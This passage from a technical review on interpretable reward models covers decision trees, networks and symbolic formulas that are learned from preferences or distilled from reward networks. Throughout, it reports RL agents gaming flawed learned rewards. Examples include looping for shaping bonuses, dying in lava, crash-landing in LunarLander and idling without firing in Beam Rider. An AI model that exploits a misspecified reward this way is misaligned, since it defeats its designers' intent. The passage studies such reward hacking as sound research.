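Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a reward with much the same defect, though theirs was hand-written and not a tree. Their agents had to cross a small grid to a goal while seeing only the squares around them. The potential rose as an agent got closer to the goal. In one condition, the bonus kept every increase in potential and replaced every decrease with zero, so an agent moving in a loop received the sum of the increases along it. Shuttling between two neighbouring squares forever is worth about 2 after discounting, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. Some agents trained with proper shaping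 learned faster than agents with no shaping, though this depended on how the researchers measured distance.

In one of their tasks, stepping into lava ends the run. The potential is −1 at the start and must be 0 wherever a run ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. An agent that continues to the goal collects the same total over several steps. Yet shaping based on straight-line distance more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training.

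A tree could make this worse by keeping the reward of 0.5 and rounding the steps of 0.12 to zero. The shaping would then reward the agent for dying and give it nothing for reaching the goal. Only the task reward would still favour the goal.

A reward network can learn shaping unintentionally from the comparisons it is trained on. The usual method assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers what happens if people instead judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. The network then learns an approximation of the *advantage*, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. The exact advantage is a heavily shaped reward that has the same best policies as the original.

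Errors in the learned approximation can give a loop a positive total reward. Without discounting, the best policy then never finishes the task. If every loop has a negative total, the best policy always finishes, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared agents that used the learned function as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better.

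A tree fitted to the exact advantage could not create a profitable loop, because the advantage is never positive and each leaf predicts an average of it. But a real network's zero point is arbitrary, so its outputs may all be too high. If every reward is raised by 0.05, a 20-step loop of actions with zero advantage earns 1, whether the reward comes from the tree or the original network.

### FoodLava and LunarLander with one person's feedback

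Bewley and Lecue observed threshold exploits in trees learned directly from human comparisons while the agent was training. One of the two researchers made all the comparisons, watching pairs of runs side by side and rating which was better. The algorithm collected ratings and updated the tree every ten episodes. After a set number of episodes, it stopped updating the tree while the agent kept learning.

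In the first run of each task, feedback stopped after 100 episodes. The agent quickly reached a high learned reward, but its gold return gradually fell once the tree stopped changing. In FoodLava, the leaf with the highest reward included the food and some area beyond its edges, and the agent sometimes stopped short of the food.

In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed. The agent came down fast and didn't slow down near the surface, which the gold reward counted as a crash.

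The way the two rewards add up over a run helps explain the crash. LunarLander's own reward is mostly a change in potential, which rises as the craft nears the landing pad, slows down and straightens up. It also gives 100 for a landing and −100 for a crash. A craft that stays still near the ground gets no more reward from the change in potential, but the tree rewarded the agent for every step it spent there. Bewley and Lecue had also changed the task so that every run lasted 300 steps, even after a crash, so a faster descent gave the agent more steps of high reward. The agent therefore had the same incentive to hurry as in the car example, and the leaf gave slow and fast craft the same reward.

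They then ran each task again with the same number of ratings, about 600, spread over more of the training.

| Task and run | Episodes with feedback | Episodes on the fixed tree | Where the tree's reward was high | Gold return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoodLava, first | 100 | 300 | Around the food and past its edges | Fell after feedback stopped |
| FoodLava, second | 300 | 100 | Within the food | Close to an agent trained on gold |
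| LunarLander, first | 100 | 100 | Near the ground, at any vertical speed | Fell after feedback stopped |
| LunarLander, second | 190 | 10 | At low vertical speeds | Close to an agent trained on gold |

The second LunarLander tree had learned to give a negative reward for descending faster than 0.55, and the agent slowed down as it approached the ground. The tree still gave the same reward for all speeds within a leaf, but this did no visible harm because the landings no longer counted as crashes. In FoodLava, the second tree shrank from 17 leaves at episode 60 to nine at episode 300, and its edges still ended up tight around the food.

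Since the number of ratings hardly changed, their timing is the most likely reason for the improvement. The person could mark down overshooting leaves and hard landings once the agent began producing them. But Bewley and Lecue made only one run of each kind, and the person rating the second runs already knew how the first had failed. The second runs also left less time for an exploit to develop after feedback stopped. LunarLander had only ten episodes left, so the lack of a late decline there is weak evidence of improvement.

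### A useful threshold

An agent can stay close to a threshold without exploiting it. In the aircraft-chasing task, the gold reward subtracts 100 for every step below an altitude of 50 and otherwise does not depend on altitude. The best tree learned this limit, and agents that planned with it flew just above 50, dropping below it in only 8 of 500 flights.

Here the tree and the gold reward both score flying at 51 the same as flying at 90, so the agent loses no gold reward by staying near the threshold. In the speed example, by contrast, the gold penalty rises smoothly, and only the tree has a step.

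The tree has to place the limit accurately, though. If it had put the limit at 47, an agent flying at 48 would lose 100 at every step, or 2,000 over 20 steps. The method for choosing splits made a difference. Bewley and colleagues report that the best tree grown by variance splitting did not seem to have learned the limit precisely, and that its low-altitude flights often failed to close in on the other aircraft. An engineer who can read the tree could raise the limit to 55 as a safety margin, which would be difficult in a network that has no single number for it.

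The low-altitude leaf contained only 30 time steps from four flights, but it was reliable because many comparisons supported it. In 49 comparisons, one flight had entered this leaf and the other had entered the neighbouring leaf above the altitude limit, and all 49 favoured the flight that had stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. An obvious safeguard against leaves like leaf 13 is to require a minimum number of states in each leaf, but a minimum of 50 would have removed the altitude limit along with leaf 13.

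A program with access to the gold reward made these comparisons, so they were perfectly consistent about the limit. People might be less consistent. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), a later paper on reward trees, also used a program's comparisons and left tests with human experts to future work.

### Would distillation change the mechanism?

All the trees in these experiments were learned directly rather than distilled. A distilled tree would still give the same reward throughout each leaf, but a split could be missing for different reasons. The first LunarLander tree had no speed limit because it had not learned one from the early comparisons. A distilled tree would have none if R had not learned one, or if R had learned one but pruning removed it from the tree.

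Distillation could place edges more precisely, because R can score any state and a distiller can therefore test more points between two samples. Seven further tests, each halving the remaining interval, would narrow a gap of 1.2 to less than 0.01. But this only finds where R changes, which may not be where G changes.

Often R has no sharp edge, and distillation can then turn a harmless error in R into an exploit. Suppose the food starts at position 8, while R rises steadily from 0 at position 6 to 1 at position 9. R wrongly rewards positions between 6 and 8, but this is harmless because an agent trained on R keeps going until it reaches 9. With data spread evenly from 5 to 10, variance splitting puts a threshold at 7.5 and gives 0.15 below it and 0.85 above it. An agent trained on this tree can stop at 7.5, where the gold reward is zero, and it will do so if there is any penalty for moving.

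One more split in the upper leaf, at about 8.4, would solve the problem by giving the highest reward only inside the food. With 1,000 sampled states, this split lowers the squared error by about 11, compared with about 122 for the first split. A pruning penalty of 20 would therefore remove the extra split.

Broken cancellation is probably a greater danger for distilled trees than for directly learned ones. Bewley and colleagues spread each flight's return evenly over its steps, which blurs any sharp gains and losses that were meant to cancel. A distiller copies R's reward for each step separately, so the large gains can survive while the small losses disappear. In an environment with a limited number of states, a program can check for this without a trained agent by searching for the loop that earns the most under S and then adding up R's rewards for the same loop.

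## What surrogates reward outside the data

An agent trained on S may reach states outside the sampled data, where S can differ from the original reward even if the two match closely on the data. If the agent gets more reward from S because of this difference, its behavior is an *extrapolation exploit*. The values S assigns to these states depend largely on whether S is a network, a tree or a formula.

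Suppose the original reward is R = 0.2x, where x is speed, and the data cover speeds from 0 to 5. Three surrogates stay within 0.125 of R over that range. Two are the formulas 0.3x − 0.02x² and 0.1x + 0.02x². The third is a tree with four leaves of equal width, whose top leaf outputs its mean reward, 0.875.

| Speed | R = 0.2x | 0.3x − 0.02x² | 0.1x + 0.02x² | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
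| 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.875 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 50 | 10 | −35 | 55 | 0.875 |

Within the data, one formula overestimates the reward by exactly as much as the other underestimates it, so their average squared errors are identical. At a speed of 50, which is outside the data, their outputs differ by 90.

### Networks continue in straight lines

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. The function such a network computes is made of a finite number of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that the slope of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a constant along any direction from the origin, and that the difference from that constant shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t at distance t.

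The proof assumes an extremely wide network trained on squared error in tiny steps, whereas reward networks usually learn from comparisons. But Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Almost as soon as the inputs moved outside the training data, a straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in their outputs.

The line can have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues prove that a network learns a linear target correctly everywhere if it has enough data and the data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the data became much larger. Control data often have similar gaps. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, for example, few if any recordings showed the spoon behind the person's head.

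In one robot arm experiment, a wrong slope in the reward network led an agent to spin with its arm folded. The network correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of an arm reaching the target. Yet it gave the spinning agent a total reward of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for an agent trained on the true reward.

Some networks' outputs instead tend towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this tendency in tests on eight image and text datasets, reported in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. The constant was often close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. An agent that learns from camera images might therefore find the network's reward almost flat outside the data. But they also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool a network. An agent searching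 for high reward might come across similar inputs.

A network built from smoother units does not necessarily level off outside the data either. A single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides.

### Trees repeat a leaf

A tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf, even beyond the range of the data. In the example, every speed above 3.75 falls in the top leaf, so the reward is 0.875 at a speed of 5 and at 5 million. A soft tree's reward usually approaches one leaf's value too, because its routing probabilities approach 0 or 1 far from the boundaries.

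Random forests, which average many trees, inherit this behaviour. In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), for example, a forest predicted the same radius for a planet at any stellar temperature below 4,500 K. A forest's predictions also never leave the range of the outputs it was trained on (*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, 2019). Forests therefore predict poorly outside their training data. In *Progression* (2024), an ordinary random forest did worst of four methods in every test on data shifted beyond the training range.

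A tree's reward also stays the same when a feature the tree does not test changes. If the tree splits only on the angle of a pole, it gives the same reward for a given angle wherever the cart is, including at positions that never appear in the data.

With distillation, the engineer can choose where the flat region begins, because R can score states at any speed. If the sample covers speeds from 0 to 50, a four-leaf tree gives 1.25 to the slowest quarter and 8.75 to the fastest. That tree follows R more closely at high speeds, but R's values there only extend a line learned between 0 and 5. Sampling more widely therefore improves fidelity to R, but may also carry an exploit over from R to the tree.

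### Formulas follow their algebra

In a polynomial, the highest power eventually outweighs the other terms, even if its coefficient is tiny. Division can produce extreme values much sooner. The formula 1/(6 − x) rises from 0.17 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 5, but it reaches 100 at 5.99 and turns negative beyond 6.

In *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*, Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) developed a method to reduce this danger. During training, they regularly sampled unlabelled points from outside the data and penalised any formula whose denominator came too close to zero or whose output grew too large. They tested the method on the equations of motion of a pendulum attached to a cart. The table gives the median error of ten runs inside the data, and the median and worst errors outside it. Always predicting zero would have given an error of 0.96.

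| Method | Error inside the data | Median error outside | Worst error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, Sahoo and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.06 | 4.20 |
| Formula, Eureqa (an evolutionary search program) | 0.012 | 0.19 | 17.2 |
| Neural network | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The formulas from the new method usually extrapolated better than the network, but in a bad run they did far worse. This could not be predicted from the errors inside the data, which were too similar.

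About 40 labelled points from outside the data were enough to pick out the right formula from more than a hundred candidates. For a surrogate reward, R could label such points automatically, but those labels would select the formula that best copies R's straight lines. Finding the formula closest to G would require people to judge those 40 states.

A distilled formula can extrapolate better than the network it came from. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, trained ReLU networks on data from 13 known equations, distilled each network into a formula, and tested both at up to twice the original range. The formula had the lower error on all 13. On one equation, the formula's mean squared error was 0.08 and the network's was 30.8.

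This is some of the best evidence for the hopeful hypothesis, since simplification removed errors that the network made outside its data. But this improvement depended on finding the right form for the formula. On the same equation, a program that fitted formulas directly to the data had an average error of about 86 million. The true functions were also short formulas, which human preferences may not be. And Morales and Sheppard used the network only to find the form of each formula, then fitted the coefficients to the original data. A distiller has no original reward values to fit, only R's outputs and the comparisons R was trained on.

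Even a surrogate with the right form may be inaccurate outside the data. For an equation with an exponential term, adding 1 per cent noise left the error inside the data at about 0.001 but raised the error outside it from 0.3 to 205. Morales and Sheppard explain that a small error in an exponential's coefficient becomes a large one at high inputs.

Adding training points where data are scarce helps only sometimes. In *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to label a few hundred such points, then added them to a formula's training data. Outside the well-covered region, the formula's error fell by 39 to 50 per cent on three datasets and barely changed on a fourth. On two wine-quality datasets, it rose by 17 and 31 per cent.

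None of these formulas served as a reward, so the experiments measure errors in prediction, not what an agent would do with them.

### Which errors attract an agent

In the example, suppose that R is correct up to a speed of 5, but that anything faster damages the machine and has a gold reward of −10. An agent trained on R accelerates as much as it can, because each extra unit of speed earns another 0.2. The formula 0.1x + 0.02x² gives it an even stronger incentive to accelerate.

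The formula 0.3x − 0.02x² peaks at a speed of 7.5, so an agent trained on it stops accelerating there, which is fast enough to damage the machine. The formula's error is larger at a speed of 50, where it gives −35, but this does no harm because the agent never goes that fast. It would only mislead an engineer who wanted to know what R gives at 50.

A surrogate reward that is too low in some states can still hurt performance if a good policy would have used those states. If the gold reward were 0.2x at every speed, an agent trained on the same surrogate formula would stay at a speed of 7.5 and earn 1.5 per step, instead of the 10 available at 50.

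The tree gives no extra reward for going faster than 3.75, so it does not attract the agent to unsampled speeds. Bounded leaf values protect against extreme rewards in the same way. This protection limits the agent's gains under S but not its losses under G. For example, if the agent also earns a small bonus for the distance it covers, it will drive as fast as possible, and the tree will still give it 0.875 per step while the gold reward is −10.

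Flat extrapolation can also remove a useful penalty. Suppose R peaks at a speed of 3 and falls by 0.2 for each further unit, from 1 to 0.6 at a speed of 5, the edge of the data. The network extrapolates this decline to −0.4 at a speed of 10, which discourages the agent from going that fast. A tree whose last leaf covers speeds from 4 upwards gives 0.7 at 10, compared with 1 for the best state in the data.

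*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) proposes replacing the constant value in each leaf with a small statistical model. Farther from the leaf's data, the model's uncertainty grows and its prediction returns to a preset average. In a reward tree, an engineer could set that average low to make unfamiliar states unattractive to the agent, though these leaves are harder to read than constant ones.

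### CartPole at the edge of the track

Kalra and Brown's CartPole experiment shows what can happen when a reward is flat where it should vary. They learned their reward tree directly from comparisons rather than distilling it from a network.

Kalra and Brown collected data by pushing the cart at random for 200 steps at a time. A program then used the gold reward to compare 20-step clips, and the researchers trained each reward on 2,000 of these comparisons.

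The tree could use both the cart's position and the pole's angle, and its class leaves could return 0 or 1. But the pole usually fell long before the cart left the track, so the tree learned no clear boundary at the track's limits, 2.4 units from the centre on either side. For comparison, Kalra and Brown trained a neural network with two layers of 16 units on the same data.

They then trained agents on each reward with ten random seeds, using two sets of starting positions. In one, the cart began within 0.05 units of the centre, as in the data. In the other, it began between 2.35 and 2.45, at the edge. The table gives the mean gold return out of 200, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results.

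| Training reward | Central start, mean | Central start, interquartile mean | Edge start, mean | Edge start, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 (0.0) | 200.0 | 7.7 (2.1) | 7.9 |
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 (28.1) | 200.0 | 8.8 (3.7) | 8.3 |
| Neural network | 156.3 (59.0) | 179.5 | 20.7 (39.2) | 8.8 |
| Gold reward | 200.0 (0.0) | 200.0 | 172.0 (45.6) | 185.3 |

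From the edge, agents trained on the tree or the network learned to balance the pole but did not keep the cart on its track. The task was possible from there, since gold-trained agents scored 172.0.

The network's averages are hard to interpret because its results varied so much. From the centre, three of its ten agents seem to have lost skills they had already learned (catastrophic forgetting), so the gap between the network's 156.3 and the tree's 200.0 is weak evidence that the tree was a better reward. From the edge, the network's mean of 20.7 is higher than the tree's, but its interquartile mean is only 8.8. One run near 130 and nine near 8 would produce almost exactly the mean and spread in the table.

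The tree therefore did not prevent the failure, since the comparisons lacked a limit that neither flat nor linear extrapolation could supply. Distilling the network into a tree would not have supplied it either, because the network had no such limit.

The tree only made the gap visible before training. Kalra and Brown call this kind of fault *silent misalignment*, because an agent can score a perfect 200 from the usual start while its reward is wrong. To spot the fault, a reader still has to know that the cart's position matters, which is easier with two features than with fifty.

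If a distilled tree lacked such a boundary, an engineer could check whether pruning had removed it or R never had it by using R to score an upright pole at several cart positions, from the centre to well beyond 2.4. If the scores hardly change, R never had the boundary.

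## How well agents trained on tree and symbolic rewards perform

In CartPole, Kalra and Brown trained some agents on a tree reward and others on a network reward, then scored both groups on G. But they fitted both rewards to the same comparisons instead of training one to imitate the other, so the experiment did not test replacing a network with its surrogate.

### What a fair test needs

A direct test would fit S to the outputs of one frozen reward network R, train new agents on R and on S, and compare their returns under G. Both sets of agents would use the same algorithm and starting states, with rewards rescaled to the same range and sign. R should have a known fault, because otherwise S has nothing to remove. The networks that Tien and colleagues trained would be suitable, as would the frozen Atari networks of Ibarz and colleagues, because agents trained on them learned the wrong behavior.

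If agents trained on the surrogate reward S do better than those trained on the original network R, this might be because S was distilled from R, because S is a tree, or only because S is simple. Separating these explanations requires two controls. The first is a tree with as many leaves as S, fitted directly to the comparisons that trained R. The second is a network with fewer units or a stronger weight penalty, adjusted until it predicts unseen comparisons about as well as S does.

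| Agents to compare | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Trained on S and on R | The effect of the swap |
| Trained on S and on a directly learned tree | The effect of copying R instead of learning from people |
| Trained on S and on the regularised network | The effect of the tree's form, apart from its simplicity |
| Trained on each reward and on G | The gold return that each reward loses |

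A single score at the end of training cannot distinguish reward hacking from poor learning. An agent may score badly on G because it never learned to earn S, or because it earned a lot of S in ways that G does not reward. The test should record each agent's return under S, R and G at several stages of training, or at several search budgets if the agent plans ahead. If an agent is hacking S, its return under S rises while its return under G falls. The ranking of the rewards may also depend on when training stops, for example if agents trained on S do better after a million steps but agents trained on R do better after ten million.

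Chance affects the results both when R learns from a particular set of comparisons and when an agent trains on the learned reward. Training ten agents on one network and ten on its surrogate therefore gives evidence about that network only. Detecting a difference between the two rewards can also take many agents. If returns vary between agents with a standard deviation of 100 and the true difference in mean return is 50, an experimenter needs about 63 agents per reward for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The studies below used five or ten agents per reward.

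### The missing experiment and its nearest relative

No study of control tasks appears to have distilled a reward network and trained agents on the result. Kalra and Brown suggest distilling reward networks known to cause unintended behaviour into trees, but to understand the networks rather than replace them. The 2026 distillation papers *ReShap* and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* copy policies instead of rewards. A policy tree chooses the actions itself, so an error does only as much harm as the wrong action it produces, whereas training on a distilled reward would push the agent to exploit the reward's errors.

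The closest experiment, in the undated preprint *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, uses AI Feynman, a program that fits a neural network to labelled data and then searches the network's gradients for patterns. For example, if the output stays the same when a robot and its goal move by the same amount, only the difference between their positions matters, so the program replaces the two positions with that difference to simplify the problem. It produces a set of formulas in which the longer ones are more accurate. A person picks one of the three most accurate formulas and may edit it before an agent trains on it.

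The program scores each formula by its fit to the original labels, so this is not quite distillation. The network guides the search, but the formula need not copy the network's mistakes. The control is still close to the right one, because the researchers also trained agents directly on a network fitted to the same labels with the same settings. They used five random seeds throughout.

They began with mazes in which a program supplied the rewards. Where the gold reward was the negative distance to the goal, AI Feynman found it exactly. Where the gold reward was e to the power of minus the distance, it found something else. For a point moving through a large maze, the formula was

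S = 0.1 × exp(cos Δx + cos Δy),

where Δx and Δy are the agent's horizontal and vertical distances from the goal. Agents trained on this formula ended with scores similar to those of agents trained on G, and varied less. The researchers credit its gentler slope, which gives an agent some guidance far from the goal. The network fitted the labelled states well but was badly wrong elsewhere.

The formula also gives an agent 6.28 units to one side of the goal the same reward as an agent at the goal, because a cosine repeats every 6.28 units. Those scores don't reflect this fault, perhaps because the maze was too small for it to matter. The agents also learned from stored data, with an algorithm that keeps them close to the recorded actions, so they had little chance to find false goals.

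In the next tests, four people watched recordings of a simulated robot arm and labeled the reward at fewer than a tenth of the states. A program filled in the rewards between those labels by linear interpolation. The gold-standard measure was how close the hand or the object ended up to its goal.

| Task | Labelled steps | Did the formula equal the gold reward? | Agents trained on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
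| Reach for a point | 2,500 | No | Worse than on G, about level with the network |
| Push a block | 1,000 | No | Better than on G or the network |
| Slide a puck | 1,000 | Yes | Level with G, far better than the network |
| Reach for a point | 10,000 | Yes | Worse than with 2,500 steps |
| Push a block | 5,000 | Yes | Clearly better than the network |
| Slide a puck | 3,000 | No | Better than the network, worse than on G |

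The larger datasets came from earlier in the pilot agent's training, so they contained more poor behaviour and noisier labels. With the whole dataset, the agents learned nothing useful from either the formulas or the networks.

The formulas' lead over the networks is the most direct support for the hopeful hypothesis in any control task, but several things weaken it. Someone who knew the task chose each formula, while nobody chose among the networks in this way. Oddly, agents in the reaching task did worse when the formula was exactly right than when it was wrong, though with only five seeds, this and some of the other differences may be due to chance. The preprint reports final distances but does not track the learned reward alongside them, so the networks' poor results could come from reward hacking or from a weak training signal.

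The last sliding formula shows how a short reward can still mislead its reader. On a flat table, it reduces to

S = −23 × (Δx × Δy)².

Swapping Δx and Δy leaves this formula unchanged, so it weights the two distances equally, although the researchers conclude that the labellers cared more about distance along the y-axis. The reward reaches its maximum of zero whenever either distance is zero. A puck that is level with the goal but half a metre short of it therefore gets the same reward as one on the goal.

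### Aircraft tasks

Bewley and colleagues ran the most careful test of trees against networks, though they learned both kinds of reward directly from comparisons of flights. The agent flew a simulated aircraft in three tasks: joining another aircraft in formation (Follow), chasing one that turned at random (Chase), and approaching a runway (Land). In each run, a program made 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, and they repeated every run ten times. The learned rewards could use 30 features of the flight, while the gold reward used three of these for Follow and four for Chase. Most finished trees had around 20 leaves.

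Their main measure, the *oracle regret ratio*, expresses regret as a share of what there was to lose. If π_F is an agent that plans with a learned reward F, π_G one that plans with the gold reward and π₀ a random policy, then

ratio = (J(π_G, G) − J(π_F, G)) / (J(π_G, G) − J(π₀, G)),

with median returns in place of averages. A ratio of 0 means that the agent did as well as one with access to G, and 1 means that it did no better than chance. A negative ratio means that the learned reward produced a better agent than G itself. The table gives the median of the ten repeats, with the best in brackets.

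| Task | Network | Tree split by preference error | Tree split by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

Agents trained on the reward networks had the best median performance on every task. Agents trained on the better trees lost between 4 and 12 per cent of the available return, and with the best trees, the agents' flights looked much like those of agents trained on the networks.

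The gap between the networks and the better trees shrinks from 0.120 on Follow to 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the form of the gold rewards explains this. The gold reward for Follow is a plain weighted sum, mostly of the distance to the other aircraft and the difference in tilt, and a tree needs many steps to approximate a slope. The other two gold rewards have more terms and sudden jumps, which suit a tree better. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks are too few to confirm the pattern.

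Standard regression trees split by variance, so the weakest column may be the most relevant one for an engineer who distils R with such a tree. The comparison isn't exact, because the trees in that column split on averages over whole flights, while a distilled tree would have R's score for every step.

On Follow and Land, the better trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks did but produced worse agents. This is partly because Bewley and colleagues measured accuracy on the same comparisons they had used to build the trees, with splits chosen to reduce that error. But higher accuracy on new comparisons would not guarantee a better agent either. Suppose G gives three flights returns of 10, 9 and 0, and a tree gives them 10, 1 and 0. The tree predicts every comparison correctly. If the agent must then choose between the second flight and a risky manoeuvre that leads to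 the first or the third with equal probability, the safe choice is worth 9 under G but only 1 under the tree, while the gamble is worth 5 under both. An agent trained on the tree therefore gambles, and loses 4 on average under G. In the same way, a surrogate could agree with R on every pair of clips and still train a much worse agent than R does.

The best Chase tree included features that the gold reward ignores. One of its tests penalised the aircraft for moving away from its target. Bewley and colleagues call this causal confusion, but the tree's ratio was slightly negative, and they think the extra test may have helped by giving the planner immediate feedback when the aircraft headed the wrong way. Without that feature, the tree would have been closer to the gold reward but possibly worse for training.

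They also deliberately degraded the data, with five repeats for each setting. Using a quarter of the usual data caused no major drop in performance, and the program could give the wrong answer about 20 per cent of the time before performance fell much. Trees tended to catch up with the networks as conditions got harder, as the hopeful hypothesis would predict for a simpler reward, although the networks stayed ahead in most cases. The trees were penalised for every leaf, whereas the network in the follow-up paper, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, had three layers of 256 units. The experiment didn't include a regularised network, so it can't show whether a simpler network would have caught up too.

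These results are better evidence about performance than about hacking. Each finished reward was tested with one planner, which looked ten steps ahead. The low ratios rule out severe hacking at that level of optimisation, but the planner might have found more faults with a longer horizon or a wider search. Where planning with a tree reduced return, as on Follow, the ratio alone does not show whether the planner exploited the tree or got too little guidance from it.

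### Handwritten digits

Kalra and Brown tested their differentiable trees, again learned directly from comparisons, on grids where every square shows a handwritten digit. The digit's value is the gold reward for standing on that square. The agent can move in four directions, and each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The reward function receives only the image, so it must learn to recognize the digits from comparisons between paths. The table shows the average gold return on 100 grids, as a percentage of the return of the best policy for G.

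| Digits | Leaves in the tree | Interpolation leaves, soft | Interpolation leaves, hard | Class leaves, soft | Class leaves, hard | Network | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 | 99.98 | 100 | 92.4 | 82.3 | 98.2 | 7.4 |
| 0 to 3 | 4 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 99.5 | 7.6 |
| 0 to 9 | 16 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 97.7 | 7.9 |

With interpolation leaves and soft output, the trees were always within two percentage points of the network. On the ten-digit grid, a regret ratio like the one for the aircraft would be about 0.02 for the network, 0.03 for the soft tree and 0.08 for the hard tree. Switching from the soft tree to the hard tree, which reads the reward from a single leaf, therefore increased regret more than switching from the network to the soft tree.

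Agents trained on trees with class leaves did far worse. The class leaves of the four-digit tree returned only 0 or 3, so an agent trained on it got no more reward for a 3 than for any other digit the tree grouped with it. The form of the leaf mattered more here than the choice between a tree and a network.

A tree beat the network on the two-digit grid. The gold reward there takes two values and the tree has two leaves, so the tree's form fits the task exactly. An exact fit also gives distillation its best chance of removing errors, but such a fit becomes less likely as the gold reward gets more complicated. The trees' small lead was gone by the four-digit grid.

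The shortfalls in this table are regret, but the experiment could not detect reward hacking as it develops. Kalra and Brown report only one finished policy per reward and grid, and on a board of 25 or 100 squares the agent can't go far enough beyond familiar images to find many errors in the reward.

### Atari games

Kalra and Brown also gave the trees a much harder test on two Atari games: Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and Beam Rider, where the player shoots enemy ships. The reward function received stacks of four video frames. They trained the trees on an existing set of comparisons. The baseline was T-REX, an earlier method that learns a convolutional network from such comparisons. They trained ten agents on each reward for ten million steps. The "balanced" trees had the extra penalty that pushes every node to send states left and right equally often.

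| Training reward | Breakout, mean (standard deviation) | Breakout, interquartile mean | Beam Rider, mean (standard deviation) | Beam Rider, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 20.2 (34.4) | 12.8 | 237.2 (322.2) | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard | 50.0 (105.3) | 16.6 | 189.4 (284.6) | 64.1 |
| Balanced tree, soft | 83.5 (130.9) | 29.3 | 39.9 (40.7) | 30.2 |
| Balanced tree, hard | 51.5 (100.6) | 15.0 | 107.6 (288.2) | 7.6 |
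| T-REX network | 58.3 (42.4) | 48.9 | 323.1 (335.9) | 254.9 |

On both games, agents trained on the original reward network have a higher interquartile mean, which a few lucky runs can't inflate, than agents trained on any of the trees. On Breakout, the balanced soft tree has a higher ordinary mean than the network, 83.5 against 58.3. But with only ten agents each and so much variation between them, the standard error of that difference is about 43, so it could easily be due to chance.

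Hard outputs lowered the interquartile mean in three of the four pairs and changed it little in the fourth, the unbalanced Breakout tree. On each game, the tree that trained the best agents was a soft one, whose rewards an engineer could not trace to a few decisions.

To see what a tree had learned, Kalra and Brown sorted game frames by how strongly each node sent them left or right. The Breakout trees rewarded frames in which many bricks were missing. They found no sign that the trees detected the moment when the ball hits a brick, which is what scores points. An agent has to hit bricks to clear them, but once it has cleared enough for its frames to reach the leaf with the highest reward, it would keep collecting that reward without hitting any more.

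In Beam Rider, the fault was more serious. The first node of one tree separated frames where the player hits a ship from frames where it misses. The next node gave a reward of 1 to frames where a hit seemed imminent and 0 to frames where the ship had just exploded. An explosion appears as a yellow flash, but the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently learned to give every yellow flash a low reward.

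Many of the trained agents moved to one end of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. A reward that penalizes explosions would encourage this, since an agent that doesn't shoot causes none. But agents trained on the T-REX network did the same in several runs. The network may also have failed to distinguish the two flashes, or it may have had a different fault with the same result. Kalra and Brown could not tell which from the network, though they had found the tree's error before training an agent.

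This is better evidence of reward hacking than the digit grids offer, because the researchers found a specific error in the reward and then saw agents behave as expected from that error. They did not publish the learned return during training, so a rise in the learned reward alongside a fall in the gold score can only be inferred. Beam Rider would also suit the missing experiment, because the comparisons are public, the game supplies a gold score, and the network already fails in a recognisable way. Distilling T-REX into a tree and training agents on it would show whether they start to shoot.

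### Trees fitted to recordings

Bewley and Lecue plotted both the learned reward and the gold reward throughout training, which the studies above mostly did not. Their four tasks were Pendulum (swinging up a pole and balancing it), LunarLander, FoodLava and RoboCar. The recordings again came from a pilot agent trained on each task's own reward. A program with access to that reward rated about 600 pairs, and the algorithm learned a tree directly from the ratings. Five new agents then trained on each finished tree.

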